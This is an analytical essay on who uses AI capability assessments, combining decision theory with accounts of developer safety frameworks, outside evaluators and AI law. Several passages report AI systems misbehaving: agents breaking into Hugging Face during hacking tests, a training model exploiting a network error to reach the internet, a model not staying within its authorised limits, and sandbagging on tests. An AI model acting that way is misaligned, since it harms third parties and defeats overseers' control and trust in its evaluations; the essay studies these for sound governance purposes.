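# Who Uses AI Capability Assessments, and Which Decisions Give Them Their Value

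## What it means for an assessment to be worth something to a decision-maker

An AI capability assessment is a test or set of tests of what an AI model can do, such as whether it can find and exploit flaws in software or talk a beginner through a laboratory procedure. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) separates such tests from impact evaluations, which measure what happens once people use a system. Developers assess their own models, governments do it through specialised institutes, and nonprofits, universities and small companies do it from outside. Assessments are usually meant to inform a decision, so their worth depends on who is deciding and what they could do differently after reading them.

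### What assessments test and who runs them

Much of the policy argument concerns dangerous capabilities. Google DeepMind's 2025 paper on artificial general intelligence (AGI), *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, defines a dangerous capability evaluation as a test of whether a system is near or past a capability threshold, here a level of ability that makes severe harm possible. Testers can rarely measure that ability directly. They can't, for example, let an amateur try to build a biological weapon with a chatbot's help, so they set a proxy task, such as a multiple-choice exam on how to synthesise a pathogen, and infer the ability from the result.

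The UK government's testing body, the AI Security Institute (AISI), was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which dates from before the change, lists four areas of work. One is misuse, especially in chemistry, biology and cyberattacks. Another is the effect of models on people and society, including how far a model can manipulate what its users believe. A third is whether AI agents, systems that carry out sequences of actions on their own, could act in ways that limit human oversight. The fourth is safeguards, which are not strictly a capability. Testers try to break the protections that a developer has put around a model.

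The methods differ in how much time and effort they take. Automated question sets take little, since a second model grades the answers against a rubric written by experts. Agent tasks are often "capture the flag" contests, in which the model must break into a target computer and retrieve a hidden string. In expert red teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help out of the model. Uplift studies measure how much better people do with the model than with only existing tools such as internet search. UK AISI describes running these methods in tiers. The automated tests take a few days. If they turn up something worrying, the institute spends a week or two on closer manual work, and if that is worrying too, it spends several weeks on red teaming and uplift studies.

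Developers have the best view of their own models. According to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), they see user data, internal red-team results and commercial figures, while regulators cannot observe a developer's capabilities directly and rely on public leaderboards, technical reports, audits and the press. Developers also have the clearest conflict of interest, since a bad result may mean losing a product. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) weighs that conflict against the skill and inside information that good tests require. It describes four ways to develop tests: governments build them, governments hire contractors, governments or others fund third parties through grants, or AI companies build them.

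Government institutes have access and expertise that outsiders lack, particularly where a test draws on national security information. AISI's American counterpart is the Commerce Department's model-testing centre, CAISI, renamed CAISSI in autumn 2026. Government backing does not give a testing body the power to act on its results. Two of the twelve people interviewed for *Evaluation Cards* (2026) run evaluations at a North American government agency that has no regulatory role and whose job is to inform policymakers and the public. Independent evaluators cannot stop a release either. They are a mixed group, and the interviewees in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) include staff of nonprofits, companies, a university and a civil society organisation.

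The people who produce findings are often not the people who could act on them. *Real-World AI Evaluation* (2026) makes the related complaint that evaluations are shaped by the audience they serve, which is still mostly model developers and product teams. To judge how much that matters, we need a way to say what a finding is worth to a given reader.

### The value of information

In the 1960s, statisticians and decision theorists worked out how to measure the value of information to a decision-maker. Raiffa and Schlaifer wrote *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961) for people who must choose under uncertainty and can gather more evidence first. One of their examples is a choice between two agricultural processes, one with a known profit and one whose profit depends on a quantity that trials could help to estimate. Ronald Howard, an engineer and a founder of decision analysis, developed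 the same idea a few years later as information value theory.

The calculation starts from the options open to the decision-maker and that person's present beliefs, the prior. Find the option with the best expected result. Then, for each finding that the test could produce, update the beliefs and find the best option again. Average those results, giving each finding the weight of its probability, and subtract the expected result of the best choice without the test:

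value of a test = Σ P(z) × max E[u(a) | z] − max E[u(a)]

Here z is a possible finding, a is an option, u(a) is how well that option turns out, and E is an expected value. Each "max" means choosing the best option, knowing the finding in the first term and not knowing it in the second.

Raiffa and Schlaifer also break the sum into pieces, one for each possible finding. The value of a finding is the expected result of the option that now looks best, minus the expected result of the option the person would have taken without it, both judged by the updated beliefs. If the finding doesn't change the choice, the two options are the same and the difference is zero. The whole test is worth zero if no possible finding would change the choice. Even a finding that multiplies someone's estimate of a danger by eight is worth nothing to them for a decision it doesn't change.

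Before subtracting the money and time a test takes, its value can never fall below zero, because the option that looks best after a finding is by definition at least as good as the old one. The lecture notes *Sequential Decisions* add that it is strictly better to wait for a free experiment that might change the final choice. Real tests cost money and take time, which reduces their value. A perfect test, one that always revealed the truth, would have some finite value to a given user, and no real test can justify spending more than that.

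Raiffa and Schlaifer use "decision" broadly enough to include a scientist's choice between treating a theory as established and doing more research. This is their answer to the objection that knowledge is worth having whether or not anybody decides anything. The broad definition is reasonable, though it would be meaningless if anything at all could count as a decision. It remains useful as long as one can name at least two things the reader might do and a finding that would change which one they choose.

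### Two tests and two users

Suppose, in arbitrary units, that open release of a model brings a benefit of 10 but does harm of 100 if the model is dangerous. Guarded release, with restricted access and monitoring, brings a benefit of only 7 but does harm of only 10 if the model is dangerous. The prior chance of danger is 1%. Without any test, open release has the higher expected value, at 10 − 0.01 × 100 = 9, compared with 7 − 0.01 × 10 = 6.9 for guarded release.

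Suppose a decision-maker can choose between two tests to screen 10,000 models, of which 100 are dangerous and 9,900 are safe. Test A catches 90% of the dangerous models and raises a false alarm on 10% of the safe ones. Test B catches 50% of the dangerous models and raises a false alarm on 1% of the safe ones.

| | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models flagged (of 100) | 90 | 50 |
| Safe models flagged (of 9,900) | 990 | 99 |
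| Chance that a flagged model is dangerous | 8.3% | 33.6% |
| Value per model to the developer | 0.49 | 0.41 |
| Value per model to the regulator | 0 | 0.35 |

The developer in this example can add safeguards, which improve the result for a dangerous model from −90 to −3, a gain of 87, and lower the result for a safe model by 3. Out of 10,000 models, test A flags 90 dangerous ones and 990 safe ones, so guarding every flagged model gives a net gain of 90 × 87 − 990 × 3 = 4,860, or about 0.49 per model. Test B flags 50 dangerous models and 99 safe ones, for a net gain of 50 × 87 − 99 × 3 = 4,053, or about 0.41 per model. The developer should prefer A, even though most of its alarms are false, because guarding a safe model lowers the result by only 3.

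The regulator faces the same stakes but chooses between allowing open release and forbidding release altogether, which yields 0. Forbidding a dangerous model saves 90, and forbidding a safe one gives up 10. Blocking every model that test A flags would save 90 × 90 = 8,100 and give up 990 × 10 = 9,900, a net loss of 1,800. A sensible regulator would therefore allow the flagged models, as it would without the test, so test A is worth nothing to it. Blocking every model that test B flags saves 4,500 and gives up 990, a gain of 3,510, or 0.35 per model.

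Each user's best choice changes at a different chance of danger. Guarded release becomes better than open release for the developer once the chance passes 3.3%, while forbidding becomes better than allowing for the regulator only once it passes 10%. An alarm from test A raises the chance from 1% to 8.3%, which is enough to change the developer's choice but not the regulator's. An alarm from test B raises it to 33.6%, which is enough to change both. Giving the developer the option to withhold the model would change nothing, since guarded release is better than no release until the chance of danger reaches 70%.

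A test's value depends on the decision-maker's beliefs as much as on their options. If the prior is 5%, the regulator's ranking flips: test A is now worth about 3.1 per model to it and test B about 2.2, because an alarm from either test is now enough to justify a ban and A catches more of the dangerous models. The developer would guard the model by default at 5%, so a test is useful to it for giving a reason to drop the safeguards after a clean result, and test A gives a much better reason (2.1 against 0.6). Raiffa and Schlaifer insist that whether to gather evidence at all depends critically on the prior in cases like these, where there is only one chance to test or each further round is costly. People who disagree about how likely danger is will disagree about which tests are worth paying for, even if neither side is making a mistake.

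A test with no value by itself can still be useful for deciding when to run a better one. With the 1% prior, a regulator could run A on all 10,000 models and B only on those that A flags. Test A flags 1,080 models. If the two tests' errors are independent, B then flags about 55 of those, 45 of them dangerous. Blocking the 55 is worth about 0.40 per model, more than B achieves alone, and the regulator runs B on 1,080 models instead of 10,000. AISI's tiers work the same way, in that the immediate use of a cheap test is to decide whether to run an expensive one.

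Unlike real assessments, the example comes with known error rates. Nobody knows what share of dangerous models a given biology test would catch. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) treats testing as a way to estimate a lower bound on what current systems can do, which fairly describes what testers get. UK AISI tries to draw out hidden ability by rewriting prompts, training the model further on the task and giving it software tools, but it acknowledges that it is a long way from being able to claim it has found the upper limit. Completing a dangerous task shows that a model can do it, but a failure may mean either that the model is incapable or that the testers did not try the right approach. The institute thinks the science is too young for independent tests to certify a system as safe, and it does not make strong claims based on automated tests alone.

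*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists three ways in which an evaluation can fail to help: testers miss the capability, readers misunderstand what it means, or other priorities override an accurate result. In the arithmetic above, a missed capability lowers the catch rate and so lowers the value. Misunderstanding has a similar effect, since the reader acts on a distorted version of the finding. An override is worse than either, because even the most accurate test has no value to a decision-maker who would go ahead whatever the result.

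### Blackwell's theorem

The developer and the regulator rank A and B differently, so when is one test better for everyone? The statistician David Blackwell answered this in the early 1950s. One test is at least as good as another for every user, whatever their options, stakes and prior beliefs, only if you can reproduce the second test by scrambling the first one's result with a random process that does not depend on whether the model is dangerous. Börgers (2023), in *Notes on Blackwell Dominance*, writes each test as a table giving the probability of every outcome in every state of the world. Test P is then at least as informative as test Q exactly when PM = Q for some table M of scrambling probabilities.

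Suppose a clerk reverses one in ten of test A's results at random before passing them on. The clerk's report flags 82% of dangerous models and 18% of safe ones. Nobody has reason to prefer the report to A, because anyone with A's results could reverse one in ten at random and do as well as the clerk's reader.

Neither test A nor test B can be reproduced by randomly altering the other's results. Lowering A's false alarm rate to B's 1% would mean discarding nine in ten of its alarms at random, which would cut its catch rate from 90% to 9%, far below B's 50%. Raising B's catch rate to A's 90% would mean randomly flagging 80% of the models it had passed, which would raise its false alarm rate to about 80%. By the theorem, some users therefore do better with A and others with B, including the developer and the regulator above.

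Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, showed that a degraded test can never beat the original. He also proved the converse for problems with two states of the world, such as "dangerous or not". Sherman and Stein extended the equivalence to tests with finitely many outcomes, and Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, gave a new proof without that restriction. With two states, one can compare tests entirely by their misses and false alarms.

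Most pairs of tests are like A and B, so the theorem implies that a claim that one assessment is better than another is usually incomplete unless it specifies a user. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) accordingly starts the design of a safety test from the decision the test will inform. Reports should also include the score behind a pass or fail mark, because some users will need the detail that the mark discards. Raiffa and Schlaifer made the same demand of scientific reports, calling it "completely intolerable" to publish results in a form from which readers cannot recover the essential data. In their example, a physicist and an engineer read the same uncertain constant, the physicist to decide whether to measure it again and the engineer to decide how much margin to build into a machine.

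### The candidate decision-makers

Several kinds of reader have a claim to be the one for whom capability assessments matter most, and each faces a different choice:

- developers, who decide whether to release a model and with which safeguards, in some cases under a published safety framework that links test results to safeguards;
- legislators and regulators, who can impose duties on developers or restrict a model;
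- governments that follow the trend from one model to the next and decide how early to prepare;
- export-control officials, who decide which technology may go to which country;
- insurers, who decide what to cover and at what price;
- companies that buy models, and must choose which one to use and what work to trust it with;
- members of the public, who choose what to use and what to demand of companies and governments.

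## The view that the developer's own release decision matters most

Only the developer can act on a capability assessment before anyone outside the company has used the model. The developer sees every result, including those it will never publish. It also has more options than any other reader, because it can train the model further, add safeguards, restrict some features, or delay or cancel the release. In the worked example above, only the developer could choose guarded release.

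Some of the harm can also happen before release. In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking ability internally, the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), from Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, points out that a check on the finished model could not have caught this, because the trouble arose much earlier in development. A regulator who looks only at products on the market would also have missed it.

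Developers can also act faster than outsiders, who would first have to learn that something had gone wrong. On 20 September 2026 a model in training at OpenAI exploited a mistake in the network's settings and got limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report. The company has since built a system that can cut off the output of research models within 35 seconds of a stop order.

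Finally, a company that has promised in a safety framework not to release a model without certain protections has a reason to build them early. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a post explaining a rewrite of its framework, Anthropic credits the original policy with pushing it to develop better classifiers, which are programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers. Anthropic is judging its own policy here, but the classifiers exist, and other companies have since adopted similar ones.

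### How a finding travels inside the company

The main document under Anthropic's latest policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026), is a Risk Report, which the company publishes every three to six months. Its own specialists assess the risks and write the draft. Colleagues, and usually some trusted outsiders, then look for gaps and weak methods. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, receive the draft and the criticism and decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for training and release.

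They then send their decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that can appoint directors. The board therefore usually learns of a decision after the executives have made it. But both the board and the Trust must approve the report when the argument for going ahead depends heavily on marginal risk, the claim that Anthropic's models add little to the danger that other companies' models already pose.

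If Anthropic releases a model that it considers significantly more capable than those it has already analysed in public, it publishes a separate analysis without waiting for the next Risk Report. If a model is used only inside the company but Anthropic judges that it brings significantly greater risks of sabotage or of automated AI research, Anthropic must publish within 30 days of that judgement. The policy also gives other people some ways to hold the two executives to account. At least 200 employees receive the full report, staff can report breaches anonymously, and the Trust can demand an external review.

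OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sorts models into levels by their capabilities in biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. A "High" model significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A "Critical" model opens an unprecedented route to such harm. The framework requires strong safeguards for High models before release, and for Critical models both before release and during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release them.

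OpenAI's staff run the tests and report the results to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of leaders from across the company. The group approves the threat models, which describe how each kind of harm could occur, and recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject these recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees those decisions. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025), a head of preparedness leads the technical work under the framework.

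By November 2026 OpenAI had added checks earlier in a model's life. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before it goes to customers. The Safety Advisory Group's role is vaguer here, since the company writes only that the group *may* review these decisions.

Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in 2024. It calls its thresholds critical capability levels and uses early-warning tests meant to raise an alert before a model reaches one. In the February 2025 version, an alert led to a response plan that went to company committees such as the AGI Safety Council for approval, whereas Anthropic gives approval to two named people.

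### Acting on "cannot rule out"

Anthropic first applied its stricter protections in May 2025, with Claude Opus 4. The version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* then in force allowed release with ordinary protections only if the company judged a model's capabilities to be sufficiently far from every threshold. Anthropic could no longer show this for biological weapons. As a precaution, it applied the stricter protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), although it had not shown that Opus 4 could give a novice serious help with such a weapon. These protections include the classifiers and better security against theft of the model.

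Anthropic later described the problem as a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could not argue that the risk was low. But this was not good evidence that the risk was high, because a model can know the right answers without being able to help someone in a laboratory. Anthropic supported a long trial with people doing real laboratory work, and the results were still ambiguous. By the time such a study ends, the company has more powerful models than the one studied.

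It makes sense to act on a finding this weak because tests give only a lower bound on what a model can do, so a rule that waited for proof of danger would often take effect too late. In the earlier example, safeguards also cost little enough for the developer to add them once the chance of danger passed 3.3%. A developer who says "we cannot rule it out" usually means a chance higher than that. Anthropic's decision could therefore make sense even if nobody there believed that Opus 4 was probably dangerous.

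By the same arithmetic, this reasoning weakens as precautions become more expensive. If the safeguards cost twice as much, the developer should wait until the chance passes 6.7%, and halting development costs far more than adding a classifier. Outsiders also find "cannot rule out" less persuasive than the developer does. Anthropic had hoped to use evidence from its thresholds to convince other companies and governments to act, but found that its own uncertainty made the case weak. This is to be expected if a government's only tool is expensive, like the ban in the example.

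On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks, and it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stronger controls, as Reuters reported that month in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*. On 18 August it disclosed further changes, which Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) connects with both the Astra finding and the July break-in. OpenAI had put its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on hold, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that new monitoring added about 20% to the computing bill.

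On 1 September, after more tests resolved its earlier doubt, OpenAI classified Astra as its first Critical model, according to *Path to Astra*. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had restarted the large training run on 28 August and began releasing Astra on 3 September. It limited the full cyber abilities to a small group of testers, as Axios reported that month in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*.

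OpenAI's response was fast and fairly impressive. The company went from a doubt to a restricted release in 27 days and gave up some training time and product features. But its framework said to "halt further development" of a Critical model until OpenAI had specified safeguards good enough for that level. OpenAI stopped only some of its work, and the halt could end once OpenAI had written the missing standard. One could read this as the rule working as intended, since the point was to force the company to write the standard. One could also argue that such a rule can never hold a company back for longer than it takes to draft a document. Which reading is right depends on whether the safeguards are good, and the capability assessment doesn't settle that.

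The decision on the next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, depended instead on evidence about alignment, meaning whether a model does what its developer intends. OpenAI had planned to release it in October but shelved it after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within the limits of what it was authorised to do, according to Reuters' September report *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. In November OpenAI was still citing it as an example of a model it was holding back until it could meet its safety standards. A capability test alone would have missed this alignment failure, but capability results still mattered because a model that exceeds its authority is much more worrying if it can also break into well-protected systems.

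### Companies write the rules that bind them

A developer has a conflict of interest in writing its release rules as well as in applying them. The company pays for the tests, chooses the thresholds, judges whether a model has crossed them, and can rewrite the policy when following it would hurt the business.

The most important policy rewrite so far is Anthropic's, from 24 February 2026. Anthropic originally promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next capability level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI. In version 3.0, the promise is no longer unconditional.

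Anthropic gave several reasons. The thresholds had turned out to be much more ambiguous than it expected. The US government had not taken up AI safety at the federal level, so the company would not get the help it had hoped for. A single company might also be unable to provide some of the protections required at the higher levels. As an example, Anthropic cited a RAND report which found that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. The company considered defining the higher levels so that it could easily comply, but rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy.

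The main argument is that if one careful developer stops while the others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic therefore promises to delay in only two situations, both involving a model that can automate AI research or greatly accelerate it. In the first, Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong protections. It will then delay until its own protections are at least as good.

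Anthropic admits that it will often not have enough information to know whether it is in either situation. It also reserves the right to pause in other cases and says it would "strongly consider" doing so. In practice, a capability finding alone no longer commits the company to stopping. The commitment also requires a finding about its competitors, and it has much less information about them.

The argument about rivals is sound but limited, and OpenAI has made a similar complaint. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, OpenAI described its autumn pause as a competitive disadvantage that it accepted without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable standards. But a developer can make this argument whenever a pause would put it at a disadvantage, which is when a promise to pause is supposed to matter.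 Anthropic also conceded that the situation it feared had not yet arisen. It gave up the commitment because it expected to be unable to keep it.

Smaller revisions point to the same difficulty. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for AI research, but said that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. It published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway. It then revised the definition of the threshold in April and again in July. Under the July text, the threshold isn't met if AI tools make progress much faster than it would otherwise be but the overall pace stays constant. Anthropic reasons that the threshold should capture runaway acceleration, and a constant pace isn't accelerating. This may well be right, but the company that redefined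 the threshold also applies it, and the threshold determines when an external review becomes compulsory and when the remaining promises to delay apply.

In May 2025, the month it first activated the ASL-3 protections, Anthropic also narrowed them by excluding sophisticated insiders from the people its security measures had to stop. The company explained that it was concerned about large numbers of users getting around the safeguards, and that theft by an employee matters little to that danger. In 2024, it had lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months to six after finding that the shorter interval led to rushed work. In the same review, it admitted that some of its tests had left out basic ways of drawing out a model's abilities, such as prompting it to reason step by step.

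Readers can fairly suspect a pattern of weakening the policy. But we know about these changes because Anthropic published each one with its reasons, and some made the policy stricter. In April 2026, for example, the company gave the Trust the power to request an external review and to approve the choice of reviewers. Without any revisions, the policy would by now be tied to tests that every new model passes. Still, an outsider reading the change log can't easily tell whether a change corrected the policy or weakened it.

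OpenAI has published less. In May, OpenAI (2026) confirmed that the Preparedness Framework remained the basis of its approach, alongside a new document on legal compliance, and by August it was rewriting the framework. The *Financial Times* had by then reported that the company disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). In November, California sued the company. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general alleges 80 incidents of "loss of control" and a culture that puts growth ahead of safety. No court has ruled on these allegations.

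Developers can act on their findings despite the conflict of interest. Anthropic and OpenAI both added costly protections in 2025 and 2026, and OpenAI held back a finished product. But the 2026 decisions came during a summer of publicised break-ins, with regulators and the press watching, so it's hard to know what either company would have done with the same results in a quiet year. A rule made in advance is valuable in such a year because it commits the company before anyone knows what a delay will cost.

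### What outside testers add

Outside testers can address part of this problem. They don't share the developer's commercial interest, they may find things that its staff missed, and they can tell the public. For years, though, developers often gave them the final version of a model shortly before release, when there was little time to change anything. Apollo Research adds that many risks depend on how a company monitors and controls its models, which nobody can learn by testing the models alone.

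On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged to let independent evaluators, now called embedded evaluators, work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match this. Later that month both companies signed a voluntary White House accord that includes a commitment to external auditors or evaluators.

Anthropic has gone further in carrying out the pledge. On 15 October 2026, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most capable models, had begun work with employee-like access and would publish its results. Anthropic says it wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything relevant to safety, since some of it would help attackers or competitors. Evaluators can see that material and report their conclusions.

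Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* reports that the METR team has six people and includes a security consultant's argument that six people cannot audit a company of Anthropic's size. That seems right if "audit" means checking everything, but six people could still examine a few important claims closely.

Anthropic's choice of Accenture, a consulting company, as another evaluator is harder to defend. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the work and that the two have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should not have other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic's own policy similarly bars reviewers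 of its Risk Reports from holding a financial interest in the company.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Apollo Research is examining whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and will set its own priorities within the agreed access. Transluce is reviewing OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire is studying the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

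The terms fall short of what Altman promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a commentary on the agreements, welcomes the choice of partners but concludes that they don't have employee-level access. Apollo's access covers six people for four months. Apollo can't publish anything based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may disclose the refusal. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not just because a finding is unfavourable.

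Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of a safety research group, who points out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages and only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with employees the company hasn't approved in advance. OpenAI replied that this kind of work has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

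The restrictions on talking to staff matter because employees know which results worried them. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for, in its words, breaking its rules on sensitive company information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. OpenAI disputes this. One of the two says former colleagues are now afraid to speak, which would make the assessors' work harder.

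Even full access wouldn't give evaluators a say in the decision. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer still decide on its Risk Reports, and OpenAI's leadership can reject advice. Before it signed, Apollo Research warned in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that the arrangement may achieve little if the findings have little influence on development decisions. Evaluators can make a result harder for a company to ignore, because they have seen it and may publish it. Whether that changes what companies do will only become clear when a published finding conflicts with a planned release.

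### What a developer needs from an assessment

Developers need tests in only a few domains. OpenAI tracks a capability only if it meets five conditions. The capability must be measurable and have a plausible path to severe harm. The harm must be on the scale that the framework defines, must be something people could not have caused with the tools of 2021, and must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. Only the three categories described above meet these conditions.

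Anthropic's July policy has four thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for AI systems with the access and ability to commit sabotage, and one for automated research. It has no separate threshold for cyberattacks, so the finding that set off OpenAI's whole response to Astra would have had no direct equivalent at Anthropic.

Within each domain, the developer needs precise measurements only near the threshold. A biology exam that every recent model passes no longer serves this purpose, even if it ranks older models well. The thresholds are mostly about uplift, so the tests need a fixed baseline. For biological weapons, OpenAI compares the help a model gives a novice with the help available from 2021 tools. For self-improvement, one sign of its Critical level is a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. No exam measures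 that, so the evidence has to come from the company's own research records.

The developer also has to know how hard the testers tried, since a low score may only reflect a quick attempt. A model may also sandbag, meaning it performs worse in a test than it would in real use. If OpenAI can't overcome this, its framework calls for a conservative upper estimate of what the model can do.

Developers can use far more detail than any outside reader. They need transcripts of individual attempts, the number of tries, results from earlier versions of the same model and the cases that testers could not explain. They also need results with the safeguards switched on, because they are usually choosing between kinds of release. That is why Anthropic's Risk Reports cover a model's capabilities, how those capabilities could cause harm and the protections in place in one document. The public version omits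 some sensitive details.

Speed can matter more than rigour, because a laboratory study that finishes after the next model arrives is too late for the release it was meant to inform. It can still improve the company's general understanding, but the developer needs a provisional answer while training is under way. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, proposes that companies have structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on their most advanced models. Under such a rule, assessments would inform the decision to keep training as well as the decision to release.

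Finally, developers need to know about one another, since Anthropic's promises now depend on its rivals and OpenAI wants shared limits on capability. On 1 December InfoCom reported OpenAI's proposal to base those limits on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, along with other tests. Companies could track perplexity as a single number from model to model. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that laboratories' figures are hard to compare and that perplexity misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's published figures come from its internal code, and outsiders can't verify them.

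## The view that assessments matter when legislators and regulators can act on them

Most people whom a dangerous AI model could harm have no say in its release. If criminals use a model to shut down a hospital's computers, the hospital and its patients bear the loss, while the developer keeps the income from its other customers. The case for sending assessment findings to public authorities is that a government answers to the people at risk and can force a company to act.

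In the earlier example, the developer counted all the harm a model might do, so it preferred guarded release once the chance of danger passed 3.3%. If it counted only a tenth of the harm, because the rest falls on other people, it would prefer guarded release only above 33%. An alarm from test A, which raises the chance to 8.3%, would then no longer change its decision. A regulator that counts all the harm but can only allow or forbid release has no use for test A either. But if the regulator can order safeguards, which are milder than a ban, it faces the same choice as the original developer, and even weak evidence like test A's is worth 0.49 per model to it.

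Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise to pause because its rivals would carry on. A law also deals with that problem, because a legal duty applies to every developer in a market at once. An authority that collects reports from all of them can compare results that the companies don't show one another.

### Two kinds of policymaker

Legislators and regulators need different evidence. Legislators decide whether a rule is needed and whom it should cover. Passing a law can take years, and by then a finding about one model is out of date, so legislators need evidence about a whole class of models and the harm they could do, even if it is imprecise about any one company.

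A regulator has to show that a particular company broke an existing rule. If the regulator relies on a test, the company's lawyers will look for faults in it.

The summer's break-ins by AI agents led to a dispute in Europe about whether existing law lets regulators act or new legislation is needed. According to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans*, four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, a lead negotiator of the EU's AI Act, argued that the present rules do not cover research, testing or development. The European Commission, which enforces the Act, replied that it can act against a provider from the testing phase onwards if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, reported that legal experts were also questioning how far the Commission's powers extend. A test score could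 not settle this disagreement, which is about what the law covers.

### What the laws require

Most of these laws apply to a model based on how much computation was used to train it, measured in floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). A later section discusses the case for using capability instead. The main instruments compare as follows.

| Instrument | What triggers it | What developers report, and to whom | What the authority can do |
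|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 training operations, or designation by the Commission | Risk assessments and serious incidents, to the Commission's AI Office | Demand information, test the model, require safeguards, fine the company, restrict or recall the model |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations; the main duties also require annual revenue above $500 million | Safety framework and release reports, to the public; incidents and summaries of risks from internal use, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation |
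| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | As in California | Safety framework, to the public; incidents within 72 hours, to the state | The attorney general can seek up to $1 million, or $3 million for a repeated violation |
| US executive order of 2 June 2026 | A decision by the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), based on a secret cyber test | Nothing compulsory; developers may give the government early access | Help choose early users; it gains no power over release |
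| UK AISI | The developer's agreement | Nothing compulsory | Test and advise |

### Europe's first months of enforcement

The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted. Those that sign its safety chapter send the AI Office a report on each covered model. But the Code did not specify how to test a model, according to ITPro's *Capgemini to lead EU consortium for AI safety and cyber risk assessment*. The AI Office has since hired a consortium led by the consulting company Capgemini to build tools for measuring cyber capabilities and to assess models on demand.

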